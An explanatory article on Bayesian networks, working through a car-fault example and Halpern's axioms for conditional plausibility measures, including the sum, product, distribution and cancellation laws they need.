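# Reasoning under uncertainty with Bayesian networks: why conditional probability alone does not suffice and what extra structure is needed

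## Bayesian networks and the calculations they rely on

A Bayesian network is a compact description of a probability distribution over many variables, made up of a graph and a set of small tables. Each node of the graph stands for a variable, and the arrows, which never form a loop, usually run from causes to their direct effects. Each node has a *conditional table*, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. A program can use the graph and tables to calculate any probability involving the variables, such as that of a fault given some symptoms or a symptom given some fault.

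Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and a leading advocate of probability in artificial intelligence, coined the term "Bayesian network" in 1985. "Bayesian" refers partly to the often subjective origin of the probabilities and partly to the use of Bayes' rule in reasoning with them. Darwiche notes in *Modeling and Reasoning with Bayesian Networks* (2009) that learning a network from data does not require Bayesian statistics. He also recounts why the field was at first wary of probability. Critics doubted that people reason with numbers, and the experts consulted for early systems were reluctant to supply any. Most researchers also assumed that a program would have to store a separate probability for every combination of states of its variables, which is infeasible with dozens of variables. Pearl proposed Bayesian networks in reply to this last objection.

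### Worlds, events and conditional probability

Suppose that a car's battery may be flat, its tank may be empty, its engine may fail to start, and its lights may be dead. A *world* is one complete way things could be, which here means one answer to each of these four yes-or-no questions, so there are 16 worlds. An *event* is a set of worlds. For example, "the engine does not start" is the set of the eight worlds in which it fails. A *random variable* is a function that assigns a value to every world. This example has four, one for each question. The letters B (flat battery), F (empty tank), S (engine does not start) and L (lights dead) stand for the events in which the answer is yes. The sign ¬ means "not", so ¬B means that the battery is not flat.

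A probability measure gives every event a number from 0 to 1. The set of all worlds gets 1, and when two events have no world in common, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The *joint probability* P(B, S) is the probability that B and S both hold, and a *joint distribution* lists the probability of every single world. The *conditional probability* of U given V is

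P(U | V) = P(U, V) / P(V),

which makes sense only if P(V) is above 0. It is the share of V's probability that falls on worlds where U also holds.

Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, reduces all probabilistic reasoning to two rules that follow from these definitions. The *sum rule* removes a variable by adding up the probabilities of its alternatives, P(S) = P(S, B) + P(S, ¬B). Peharz interprets this as ignoring something or accounting for an unknown fact. The *product rule* rearranges the definition of conditional probability into P(U, V) = P(U | V) × P(V), which builds a joint probability from the probability of V and the probability of U given V. Because U and V can be swapped, the product rule also yields Bayes' rule, P(V | U) = P(U | V) × P(V) / P(U), which turns the probability of a symptom given a fault into the probability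 of the fault given the symptom.

### From the chain rule to a graph

Repeated use of the product rule gives the *chain rule*. For the car it reads

P(B, F, S, L) = P(B) × P(F | B) × P(S | B, F) × P(L | B, F, S).

This equation holds for any four variables, in any of their 24 orders. By itself, it does not reduce the number of probabilities required. If each variable has two states, the factors need 1, 2, 4 and 8 numbers, or 15 in total. Listing the probabilities of the 16 worlds directly also takes 15 numbers, because the probabilities must sum to 1, which determines the last one.

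The saving comes from *conditional independence*. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when, for someone who already knows Z, learning either one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. The car invites two assumptions of this kind. The state of the battery has no bearing on the fuel, so P(F | B) is just P(F). And for someone who knows the state of the battery, neither the tank nor the engine has any further bearing on the lights, so P(L | B, F, S) is just P(L | B). The chain rule then shrinks to

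P(B, F, S, L) = P(B) × P(F) × P(S | B, F) × P(L | B),

with 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 8 numbers. The graph records the same assumptions. It has arrows from B to S, from F to S and from B to L, and every missing arrow stands for something left out of a factor.

The general rule has the same form. In any Bayesian network, each variable is independent of its non-descendants (the variables that cannot be reached from it by following arrows) once its parents are known, and the joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. Peharz describes this construction as the chain rule in reverse. If each variable has a conditional table and the dependencies form no loops, multiplying the tables gives a proper joint distribution.

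The order of the variables affects how many numbers the network needs. If the car's variables are taken in the order L, S, B, F, from symptoms back to faults, the engine depends on the lights, the battery depends on both symptoms, and the tank depends on the engine and the battery. The network then needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11 numbers for the same distribution. The review article *Bayesian Networks*, in *Communications of the ACM*, observes that people who build networks by hand rarely think about independence. They draw an arrow wherever they see a direct cause, and the independence assumptions follow from the arrows.

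A node with r states, whose parents have q combinations of states, needs a probability table of (r − 1) × q numbers, as *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bayesian Networks with Local Structure* (2013) sets out. The table grows exponentially with the number of parents, but the size of the whole network grows linearly with the number of nodes, provided that no node has many parents. For example, ALARM, a network for monitoring hospital patients, links 8 diagnoses to 16 clinical measurements through 13 intermediate variables, according to *Learning discrete Bayesian networks with hierarchical Dirichlet shrinkage* (2025). Each of these 37 variables has from two to four states, as *Learning Bayesian Networks with the bnlearn R Package* (2009) reports, so a full joint table would have at least 2^37 entries, about 137 billion. The network needs only 509 numbers, according to *Learning Bayesian Networks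 that enable full propagation of evidence* (2020), which also lists much higher counts for other networks, such as 71,890 for Pathfinder, a network of 109 nodes for surgical pathology.

### The car that will not start

The car's tables are as follows.

| Node | Parents | Probability that the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| B, battery flat | none | 0.01 |
| F, tank empty | none | 0.1 |
| S, engine does not start | B, F | 0.99 if there is either fault or both, 0.01 if there is none |
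| L, lights dead | B | 0.9 if B, 0.01 if ¬B |

The table omits the probabilities of "no" because each is 1 minus the probability of "yes". Even this shorthand uses *addition*, because the two probabilities must sum to 1.

The joint distribution assigns each of the sixteen worlds a probability equal to the product of four table entries. For example, the world in which everything is wrong has probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.000891.

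| Faults | S, L | S, ¬L | ¬S, L | ¬S, ¬L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, F | 0.0008910 | 0.0000990 | 0.0000090 | 0.0000010 |
| B, ¬F | 0.0080190 | 0.0008910 | 0.0000810 | 0.0000090 |
| ¬B, F | 0.0009801 | 0.0970299 | 0.0000099 | 0.0009801 |
| ¬B, ¬F | 0.0000891 | 0.0088209 | 0.0088209 | 0.8732691 |

Now the owner turns the key and the engine does not start. Only the two columns with S remain in play. One *adds* their eight entries to get P(S) = 0.11682. Adding the four entries among them that have a flat battery gives P(B, S) = 0.0099, and adding the four that have an empty tank gives P(F, S) = 0.099. Then one *divides*:

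P(B | S) = 0.0099 / 0.11682 = 0.085
P(F | S) = 0.099 / 0.11682 = 0.847

The tank is the obvious suspect, mostly because empty tanks were ten times as common as flat batteries to begin with. Then the owner tries the lights, and they are dead. Now only the column headed "S, L" counts. Its entries *add* up to 0.0099792, and the same two steps of *adding* and *dividing* give

P(B | S, L) = 0.0089100 / 0.0099792 = 0.893
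P(F | S, L) = 0.0018711 / 0.0099792 = 0.188

The dead lights lower the probability of an empty tank and raise that of a flat battery, although no arrow connects the lights with the tank. If we knew only that the lights were dead, the probability of an empty tank would stay at its prior value, P(F | L) = P(F) = 0.1. The lights lower it here only because the engine has failed, and a flat battery, which the dead lights make more likely, would explain the failure. If the owner tested the battery and found it flat for certain, the probability of an empty tank would fall back to 0.1.

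This pattern is called *explaining away*. Two unrelated causes become related once someone observes an effect they share. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* gives a well-known example in which either rain or a sprinkler could have made the grass wet. Given the wet grass, the probability that the sprinkler was on is 0.43, but it drops to 0.19 after learning that it rained. D-separation, a test on the paths of the graph, shows in advance which observations can create or block such connections.

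Explaining away was part of the case for probability in artificial intelligence. As evidence came in, the owner's belief in an empty tank rose from 0.1 to 0.847, then fell to 0.188. In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. Darwiche describes how Pearl used this contrast to argue against researchers who were then building special logics to allow for retraction.

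All these figures depend heavily on the independence assumptions. Suppose that neglected cars tend to have both faults at once, so that half of all cars with a flat battery also have an empty tank, while every entry in the car's four tables stays the same. The probability of an empty tank, given a dead engine and dead lights, is then 0.543 instead of 0.188. The tables fit both distributions. *Bayesian Networks* states that, in general, the table entries constrain the distribution but do not determine it, and that adding the independencies in the graph leaves exactly one distribution.

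### A shorter route to the same answer

Nobody lists the whole joint distribution for a network the size of ALARM. The way round it is already visible in the car. To find P(B, S, L) from the list, one adds two products of four factors each, one product for an empty tank and one for a full tank. Two of the factors, P(B) = 0.01 and P(L | B) = 0.9, are the same in both products, because neither has anything to do with the tank. One can therefore *move them outside the sum*:

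P(B, S, L) = 0.01 × 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.00891.

For a sound battery the same move gives

P(¬B, S, L) = 0.99 × 0.01 × (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0010692.

Dividing 0.00891 by the sum of the two results gives 0.893 again, and the whole calculation takes 8 multiplications instead of the list's 12. The reduction comes from the distributive law, a × b + a × c = a × (b + c). Peyrard, Cros and colleagues (2015), in *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models*, call the clever use of this law the key ingredient of efficient algorithms. In large networks, it can make an otherwise impossible calculation feasible.

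### If beliefs are not probabilities

The calculation uses addition, multiplication and division, and moves factors out of sums. With probabilities, this is all school arithmetic. But people also hold beliefs in other forms. The car's owner may know only that an empty tank would be a little surprising and a flat battery very surprising. A mechanic may be willing to say only that the chance of a flat battery is between 0.005 and 0.03. The same graph seems to suit them both, since neither thinks the fuel affects the lights. They could also fill in the tables, the owner with degrees of surprise and the mechanic with ranges.

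Calculating with degrees of surprise instead of probabilities requires new operations. If an engine can fail in several ways, each with its own degree of surprise, we need a replacement for addition to find how surprising it is that the engine fails. If we know how surprising a flat battery is, and how surprising dead lights are when the battery is flat, we need a replacement for multiplication to find how surprising the two are together. Working back from symptoms to faults requires a way to undo the new product, as division does for probabilities. The calculation can be shortened only if the two new operations obey some counterpart of the distributive law. A given way of expressing uncertainty may not have such operations, or they may not obey the necessary laws. The question is therefore what must replace the sum, the product and the laws that connect them for a graph with small tables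 to work for other kinds of belief as it does for probability.

In *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), Pearl held that the graph alone, without any numbers, captures important information about what depends on what. If so, the graph should make sense for other kinds of belief too. By 1990 Prakash Shenoy and Glenn Shafer had approached this idea through computation. Their *An Axiomatic Framework for Bayesian and Belief-function Propagation* (posted online in 2013) gives axioms that justify calculating piece by piece, both for probabilities and for belief functions, which Shafer had devised to represent the weight of evidence. In 1994 Adnan Darwiche and Moisés Goldszmidt used networks with ranking functions, which measure degrees of surprise, and results by Nic Wilson implied that networks could also represent possibility measures, which grade how possible an event is.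 *Possibilistic Conditioning and Propagation*, written in the 1990s and posted online in 2013, derives a piecewise calculation for possibility measures from a product rule and independence assumptions, just as one does for probability. Joseph Halpern, who had worked on the problem with Nir Friedman in 1995, addressed it in general form in *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks* (2001). Halpern starts from plausibility measures, which assign events values of any kind that can be at least partly ranked, and requires only that an event never gets a lower value than any event it contains. Halpern then looks for conditions under which a network can represent such a measure, and under which the graph and its tables determine the measure uniquely. For the kind of reasoning used in Bayesian networks, Halpern writes, "it does not suffice to just have conditional plausibility"; there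 must also be analogues of addition and multiplication.

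## What conditional values leave out

A network's tables consist of conditional values, and the owner who asks about the tank after a failed start also wants a conditional value. Halpern nevertheless claims that conditional plausibility is not enough. Its axioms are so weak that a measure can satisfy all of them and still be useless for a network.

### Plausibility measures

A plausibility measure, Pl, gives each event a value from some set D. The values need not be numbers, but D must have a *partial order*, in which some pairs of values may be incomparable. It must also have a least value, written ⊥ and read "bottom", and a greatest value, written ⊤ and read "top". Halpern lays down three axioms, in which W is the set of all worlds and ∅ is the event that contains no worlds:

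- Pl1: Pl(∅) = ⊥.
- Pl2: Pl(W) = ⊤.
- Pl3: If every world in U is also in U′, then Pl(U) ≤ Pl(U′).

Probability obeys these axioms, with 0 as bottom and 1 as top. The owner's degrees of surprise also obey them if the scale is reversed, so that 0 ("unsurprising") is the top and infinity is the bottom. The mechanic's ranges show why the order may be partial. Suppose the mechanic, who gave a flat battery a range of 0.005 to 0.03, puts the chance of a blown fuse at exactly 0.01. If one range counts as lower than another only when neither of its ends is higher, these two ranges are incomparable, because the battery's range starts lower and ends higher.

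In *Plausibility Measures* (2013, first published 1995), Friedman and Halpern acknowledge that Pl3, which requires a set to be at least as plausible as any of its subsets, would be wrong for some scales. Suppose Pl(U) measured how happy a person would be to learn only that the true world lies in U. A larger set could then get a lower value, because the person may prefer learning that a good outcome is certain to learning that a worse one is also possible. For uncertainty, however, they know of no systematic approach that violates Pl3. They also warn that the "plausibility function" of Dempster-Shafer theory, the theory of belief functions, is one example of a plausibility measure but that the two notions are otherwise unrelated.

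For some purposes, only the order of the values matters, as with the rules such as "birds typically fly" that Friedman and Halpern study in *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning*. A Bayesian network needs more than their order because it stores a few values and must compute the rest from them.

### Axioms for conditioning

A conditional plausibility measure gives a value Pl(U | V) to an event U given an event V. The sign ∩ below means "and", and ∪ means "or". Halpern requires the following for every V on which one may condition:

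- CPl1: Pl(∅ | V) = ⊥.
- CPl2: Pl(W | V) = ⊤.
- CPl3: If every world in U is also in U′, then Pl(U | V) ≤ Pl(U′ | V).
- CPl4: Pl(U | V) = Pl(U ∩ V | V).

CPl1 to CPl3 repeat Pl1 to Pl3 under a condition. CPl4 makes the worlds outside V irrelevant, so given V, V has the top value (by CPl2) and any event that shares no world with V has the bottom value (by CPl1).

Four more rules determine which events can serve as conditions. Acc1 requires the events to form an *algebra*: W is an event, and "not U" and "U or V" are events whenever U and V are. Acc2 requires every condition to be an event and at least one condition to exist. Under Acc3, any event that contains a condition is also a condition. Under Acc4, if V is a condition and U has a value above ⊥ given V, then U ∩ V is also a condition. Acc4 lets a person take in evidence step by step. For example, someone who can condition on a failed engine,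 and does not then consider dead lights impossible, can go on to condition on both.

None of these axioms relates the values under one condition to the values under another. Suppose the owner uses the car's ordinary probabilities until the engine fails, then switches to an unrelated probability measure that gives a flat battery probability 0.9 and an empty tank probability 0.01. The owner still obeys CPl1 to CPl4 as long as the new measure puts all its probability on worlds where the engine fails.

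A fifth axiom, which Halpern calls *coherence*, rules this out:

- CPl5: If V ∩ V′ is a condition, then Pl(U | V ∩ V′) ≤ Pl(U′ | V ∩ V′) exactly when Pl(U ∩ V | V′) ≤ Pl(U′ ∩ V | V′).

In the simplest case, V′ is W, so there is no earlier evidence, and learning V must not change the order of the events inside V. *A Qualitative Markov Assumption and its Implications for Belief Change* (2013) describes this as keeping the relative plausibility of subsets of the condition unchanged. In the car example, P(B, S) = 0.0099 is below P(F, S) = 0.099, so a flat battery must remain less plausible than an empty tank once the engine has failed. CPl5 still allows this order to reverse when the lights are also dead, because P(B, S, L) is above P(F, S, L).

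CPl5 implies CPl4. U and U ∩ V have the same worlds in common with V, so CPl5 requires their values given V to be equal. Halpern does not assume CPl5, because under mild further conditions it follows from the stronger structure that a network needs. Halpern also suggests another kind of coherence. If V and V′ have no world in common, U given V ∪ V′ should not be more plausible than both U given V and U given V′. Probability obeys this rule because P(U | V ∪ V′) is a weighted average of P(U | V) and P(U | V′).

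With infinitely many cases, even probability can break the corresponding rule. Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* discusses a lottery, devised by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, that draws a whole number, with every number equally likely. Intuitively, the chance of an even number is 1/2. But the numbers can be sorted into trios of one odd and two even numbers: {1, 0, 2}, {3, 4, 6}, {5, 8, 10}, and so on. Given any one of these trios, the chance of an even number is 2/3. Someone about to learn which trio contains the winner therefore knows in advance that the probability of an even number will rise. Each number has probability 0, and so does each trio, so the example makes sense only if one can condition on events of probability 0.

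### Conditions of probability zero

The ratio P(U, V) / P(V) is undefined when P(V) = 0, which can happen even in a small network. An owner who has just filled the tank may set P(F) = 0. The table for S still has rows for an empty tank, and their entry of 0.99 still makes sense because engines do not run without fuel, but the ratio that should define that entry is 0/0.

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the ratio P(U, V)/P(V) cannot be the definition of conditional probability because it is undefined when P(V) is 0. If someone picks a point on the Earth's surface at random, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator, is surely 1/2. But the equator has no area, so its probability is 0. In another of Hájek's examples, someone who has learned that a die landed odd gives probability 0 to "even", but should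 still give "even" probability 1 on the supposition that it landed even. Hájek keeps the ratio as a constraint that conditional probabilities must meet whenever P(U, V) and P(V) have exact values and P(V) is above 0.

Easwaran rejects the die example, arguing that conditional probabilities have no use once the condition is known to be false, because nobody will update on it or test a hypothesis with it. Easwaran finds the example of points on a sphere much stronger, because an event of probability zero may still happen there. Halpern's definition of a network avoids the dispute by letting an entry in a node's table be anything if the parents' states in that row do not form an allowed condition.

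The alternative to the ratio is to start from conditional probability and to treat P(U) as shorthand for P(U | W). The philosopher Karl Popper and de Finetti worked this out formally in the 1930s, and the idea goes back at least to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, gives three axioms for it, which are essentially those of the mathematician Alfréd Rényi from 1955:

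- CP1: P(U | U) = 1.
- CP2: P(V ∪ V′ | U) = P(V | U) + P(V′ | U), if V and V′ have no world in common.
- CP3: P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U), if V lies inside X and X lies inside U.

If P(X | U) is above 0, dividing CP3 by it gives P(V | X) as a ratio again. If P(X | U) is 0, CP3 becomes 0 = P(V | X) × 0, which holds for any value of P(V | X). Halpern explains that probabilities conditional on events of probability 0 matter in game theory, where players must consider what they would do after a move they had given probability 0.

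Because of this freedom, the unconditional probabilities no longer determine all the conditional ones. Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, says that there is no logical connection between the unconditional probabilities and those conditional on events of probability zero, so one can take the first kind from one measure and the second kind from another. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) notes that a network's tables also determine all the unconditional probabilities but not necessarily the conditional ones. Suppose the owner gives probability 0 to a flat battery and to an empty tank, and then learns that the car has at least one of these faults. Given the tables, the probability of a flat battery could now be any number from 0 to 1. To settle it, the owner needs a second probability measure to use when the first gives probability 0 to what the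 owner has learned. Sequences of such measures are one of the approaches that Halpern compares.

When no probabilities are zero, it matters less whether the joint or the conditional probability is defined first. In *1 cool trick for defining conditional probability*, Andrew Gelman points out that either can be defined from the other using the product rule. He adds that the mathematics gets tangled when people choose P(A | B) and P(B | A) separately. A joint distribution over two yes-or-no variables has only three free numbers, so four freely chosen values for P(S | B), P(S | ¬B), P(B | S) and P(B | ¬S) will usually fit no distribution. A Bayesian network avoids this problem because its arrows never form a loop.

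Conditional probability can be defined as a ratio or taken as primitive, and both approaches fit Halpern's framework. The ratio allows conditioning only on events with positive probability. Primitive conditional probability can allow more events, up to every event except ∅, as in what *Concentration Inequalities and Laws of Large Numbers under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2008) calls de Finetti's full conditional measures. The sum and product rules hold under both approaches, but the primitive approach has to include them as axioms, CP2 and CP3. Axioms CPl1 to CPl5 contain no counterpart of either rule.

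### Conditional values without independence

A construction in Halpern shows how much is missing. It turns any unconditional plausibility measure into a conditional one by setting

Pl(U | V) = (Pl(U ∩ V), V).

The conditional value of U given V is a pair consisting of Pl(U ∩ V) and a tag that records the condition V. Pairs with the same tag rank in the order of their first members, and pairs with different tags are incomparable. If Pl(U ∩ V) is ⊥, the conditional value is ⊥ instead of a pair, and if Pl(U ∩ V) equals Pl(V), it is ⊤, so all conditions share a bottom and a top. One cannot condition on V if Pl(V) is ⊥.

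The tagged measure satisfies CPl1 to CPl5 and all the rules about conditions. CPl5, for instance, holds because the order of two events given V is defined as the order of their parts inside V. The car's ordinary probabilities lead to the following values for an empty tank.

| Evidence | Ordinary conditional probability of F | Tagged value of F |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | (0.1, W) |
| lights dead | 0.1 | (0.00189, L) |
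| engine does not start | 0.847 | (0.099, S) |

Learning L leaves the ordinary probability of F at 0.1 but changes its tagged value from (0.1, W) to (0.00189, L), so F and L are not independent under the tagged measure. Dropping the tags would not make them independent, because 0.1 and 0.00189 still differ. Ordinary probability divides 0.00189 by P(L) = 0.0189, which gives 0.1 again and so puts values under all conditions on one scale.

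The same thing happens with almost any pair of events. Unless one of the two is already at the top or bottom of the scale, learning one changes the other's tag or moves the other to ⊤ or ⊥. All 16 of the car's worlds have positive probability, so no two of its four variables are independent, whatever one knows about the others. Only a graph with an arrow between every two variables fits the tagged measure, and it needs 15 table entries instead of 8. The small tables from the original network also cannot be combined to give the value of a whole world, because that requires the value of L given B, F and S. The table for L has only the value given B, and the two are no longer equal.

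One can often define a kind of product for tagged values. The value of "U and V" combines the first member of the pair for U given V with the tag of the pair for V. This product never uses the number in the pair for V, because the conditional value already contains it. For example, the entry for a failed engine given both faults is (0.00099, B ∩ F), where 0.00099 is the joint probability of the failure and the two faults. If empty tanks became half as common, this number would fall by half, although the engine would respond to an empty tank exactly as before. By contrast, each table in an ordinary network describes a single mechanism, however likely its causes are, which is partly why these tables are useful.

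### Ranges without a sum

The mechanic's ranges fail in another way. Suppose a set of probability measures represents someone's uncertainty. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any measure in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. (If the set is infinite, these are the limits that the probabilities approach.) The upper probability of U is always 1 minus the lower probability of "not U". Lower and upper probability are both plausibility measures.

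Suppose a car fails to start and one of five causes must be responsible. Two are electrical (u1 and u2), two are in the fuel system (v1 and v2), and w is anything else. Two mechanics disagree about the probabilities of these causes.

| | u1 | u2 | v1 | v2 | w | u1 or u2 | v1 or v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanic | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Second mechanic | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
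| Lower probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Upper probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each of the four electrical and fuel causes has a lower probability of 0.1 and an upper probability of 0.3, but "u1 or u2" has a probability of exactly 0.4, while "v1 or v2" ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. So no rule can compute the lower probability of a union from the lower probabilities of its parts, because it would have to combine 0.1 and 0.1 into both 0.4 and 0.2. Using the upper probabilities too does not help, since they are also the same for all four causes. The ranges leave out which mechanic gave which number. Mechanics who give u1 a higher probability give u2 a lower one, so their disagreement cancels out in the union, whereas their probabilities for v1 and v2 rise and fall together.

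The separate ranges show only that the union lies between 0.2 and 0.6. In a network, this would happen each time a variable was summed out, and the ranges could grow wider at each step. Friedman and Halpern find the same defect in belief functions. Suppose the evidence shows that a car has either an electrical fault or a fuel fault but favours neither. A belief function can then give 0 to each fault and 1 to their union. But the union of either fault with ∅, which also has belief 0, still has belief 0. Here too, the values of two disjoint events do not determine the value of their union.

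Conditioning lower probabilities also causes trouble. A natural way to define the lower probability of U given V is to take the smallest value of P(U | V) among the measures that give V positive probability. This definition satisfies CPl1 to CPl4, but Halpern uses three worlds, a, b and c, to show that it violates CPl5. One measure gives c probability 1. The other gives a probability 2/3 and b probability 1/3. At first, a and b both have lower probability 0 because of the first measure. Learning that c is false rules out that measure, so the lower probabilities become 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b. The two events were tied and are now unequal, although the new information has no bearing on the choice between them.

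A stricter rule allows V as a condition only if every measure gives it a positive probability. This rule also breaks CPl5, although Halpern writes that it avoids this problem. For example, four worlds a, b, c and d might have probabilities 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.5 under one measure and 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0.9 under the other. The lower probabilities of a and b are both 0.05. Both measures give "not d" a positive probability, so the rule allows it as a condition. Given "not d", the first measure gives 0.4 to a and 0.3 to b, while the second gives 0.5 to each. The lower probabilities are now 0.4 and 0.3, so the tie is broken again. For upper probabilities, the stricter rule also violates Acc4. In the three-world case, "a or b" has upper probability 1, but the rule does not allow it as a condition.

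The ranges of two probabilities also do not determine the range of their product. Suppose one mechanic puts the probability of a flat battery at 0.5 and another puts it at 0.25. Given a flat battery, the first expects dead lights with probability 0.4 and a dead radio with probability 0.8, while the second expects dead lights with probability 0.8 and a dead radio with probability 0.4. Both faults then have the same range given a flat battery, 0.4 to 0.8. But the probability of a flat battery with dead lights is 0.2 for both mechanics, while that of a flat battery with a dead radio is 0.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Keeping each mechanic's numbers, instead of only the smallest and largest, would solve the problem for both sums and products.

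The conditioning axioms therefore leave out both operations that a network needs. The sum, ⊕, gives the value of a union from the values of its parts: Pl(U ∪ U′ | V) = Pl(U | V) ⊕ Pl(U′ | V) whenever U and U′ are disjoint. The product, ⊗, gives the value of a conjunction from a conditional value and the value of its condition: Pl(U ∩ V | V′) = Pl(U | V ∩ V′) ⊗ Pl(V | V′).

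## The two operations and the laws they must obey

A sum and a product do not by themselves guarantee that the calculations in the car example will go through. Halpern therefore imposes laws on them. A conditional plausibility measure is *algebraic* if it obeys the rules about conditions, Acc1 to Acc4, and has a ⊕ and a ⊗ that satisfy the two equations already given, here labelled Alg1 and Alg2, and two further laws:

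- Alg1 (sum): Pl(U ∪ U′ | V) = Pl(U | V) ⊕ Pl(U′ | V), if U and U′ have no world in common and V is a condition.
- Alg2 (product): Pl(U ∩ V | V′) = Pl(U | V ∩ V′) ⊗ Pl(V | V′), if V ∩ V′ is a condition.
- Alg3 (distribution): a ⊗ (b₁ ⊕ … ⊕ bₙ) = (a ⊗ b₁) ⊕ … ⊕ (a ⊗ bₙ).
- Alg4 (cancellation): if a ⊗ c ≤ b ⊗ c and c is not ⊥, then a ≤ b.

Alg3 and Alg4 need to hold only for values that can occur together, in a sense explained below.

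### Which step needs which law

The owner found the probability of a failed start, 0.11682, by adding eight entries of the joint distribution. Under Alg1, the same step works for other kinds of value, with ⊕ in place of addition. The eight worlds are disjoint events, so combining their values with ⊕ gives the value of their union.

Alg2 supplies the entries themselves. Three uses of it give a chain rule,

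Pl(B, F, S, L) = Pl(L | B, F, S) ⊗ Pl(S | B, F) ⊗ Pl(F | B) ⊗ Pl(B),

and the independence assumptions then shorten the factors as they did for probability. The factors run from the last variable back to the first because Alg2 puts the conditional value on the left. This order may matter, since none of the four laws makes ⊗ commutative.

Alg3 permits moving the factor for the lights, 0.9, outside the sum over the two states of the tank. The other shared factor, P(B) = 0.01, is at the right-hand end of each product, so moving it out as well requires distribution from the right, and Alg3 covers only distribution from the left.

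Alg4 takes the place of division. The probability of a flat battery given a failed start is the number that gives 0.0099 when multiplied by 0.11682. If a and b both gave the right product with c, Alg4 would imply a ≤ b and b ≤ a, so a and b would be equal. Alg4 therefore ensures that there is at most one answer, but not that an answer exists.

The tagged measure described earlier has a sum and a product but breaks Alg4. Three of the car's worlds, all with a sound battery and an empty tank, show why. The engine fails and the lights are dead in w₁, the engine starts and the lights work in w₂, and the engine fails and the lights work in w₃. Both w₁ and w₂ have probability 0.0009801, and w₃ has 0.0970299. The events {w₁, w₃} and {w₂, w₃} therefore have the same tagged value, (0.09801, W). The value of w₃ given either event is 0.0970299 with that event as its tag, and multiplying by (0.09801,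 W) gives (0.0970299, W) both times. The products are equal but the two conditional values are incomparable, so the product does not determine which conditional value is the right one. In ordinary probability both conditional values are 0.99, so the problem does not arise.

The laws also make ⊥ and ⊤ behave like 0 and 1. Let d be the value of U given V. Since U is the union of U and ∅, Alg1 gives d = d ⊕ ⊥. Since V is certain given V, Alg2 gives d = d ⊗ ⊤. Similar arguments show that ⊤ ⊗ d = d and ⊥ ⊗ d = ⊥ whenever d is above ⊥.

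Coherence (CPl5) also follows if ⊗ is *monotonic* (raising either input never lowers the result) and the measure is *standard* (its conditions are exactly the events with values above ⊥). If U is no more plausible than U′ given V, then applying ⊗ with the value of V to both preserves their order, so U ∩ V is no more plausible than U′ ∩ V before conditioning on V. The converse holds because Alg4 allows the value of V to be cancelled.

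### Reasoning by cases

The *law of total probability* gives the probability of an event by splitting it into cases. Halpern derives a counterpart for every algebraic measure. Let A₁, …, Aₙ be events, exactly one of which holds in each world, let X be any event, and let Y be a condition.

1. The events X ∩ A₁, …, X ∩ Aₙ have no worlds in common and together make up X. Repeated use of Alg1 gives Pl(X | Y) = Pl(X ∩ A₁ | Y) ⊕ … ⊕ Pl(X ∩ Aₙ | Y).
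2. Some Aᵢ ∩ Y may not be a condition. By Acc4, Pl(Aᵢ | Y) must then be ⊥, and by CPl3 so must Pl(X ∩ Aᵢ | Y), because X ∩ Aᵢ lies inside Aᵢ. Adding ⊥ changes nothing, so these terms can go.
3. For each remaining case, Alg2 gives Pl(X ∩ Aᵢ | Y) = Pl(X | Aᵢ ∩ Y) ⊗ Pl(Aᵢ | Y).

Putting the last line into the sum yields

Pl(X | Y) = ⊕ᵢ Pl(X | Aᵢ ∩ Y) ⊗ Pl(Aᵢ | Y),

where i runs over the cases for which Aᵢ ∩ Y is a condition. For the car, the four combinations of faults serve as cases. With X as a failed start and no evidence, the formula becomes

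0.99 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.009 + 0.99 × 0.099 + 0.01 × 0.891 = 0.11682,

which agrees with the sum of the eight entries. If the owner has just filled the tank and gives F probability 0, the second step removes the cases with an empty tank, so the formula never needs a ratio of 0 to 0.

The derivation uses neither Alg3 nor Alg4. It also needs no separate rule for bracketing a long sum, because each partial sum is the value of a union of cases, and the final union is X whichever cases one joins first.

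### Values that can occur together

Halpern requires distribution and cancellation only for combinations of values that some events produce. A pair (a, c) is *admissible* for ⊗ if there are events for which a = Pl(U | V ∩ V′) and c = Pl(V | V′). A list of values is admissible for ⊕ if they are the values of disjoint events given the same condition. Alg1 and Alg2 never combine other values, so it does little harm if the operations break these laws elsewhere.

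Even probability needs this restriction. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so defining ⊕ for every pair of them requires a cap, such as a ⊕ b = min(1, a + b). Then 0.5 ⊗ (0.8 ⊕ 0.8) = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while (0.5 ⊗ 0.8) ⊕ (0.5 ⊗ 0.8) = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Distribution fails here, but two disjoint events can never both have probability 0.8.

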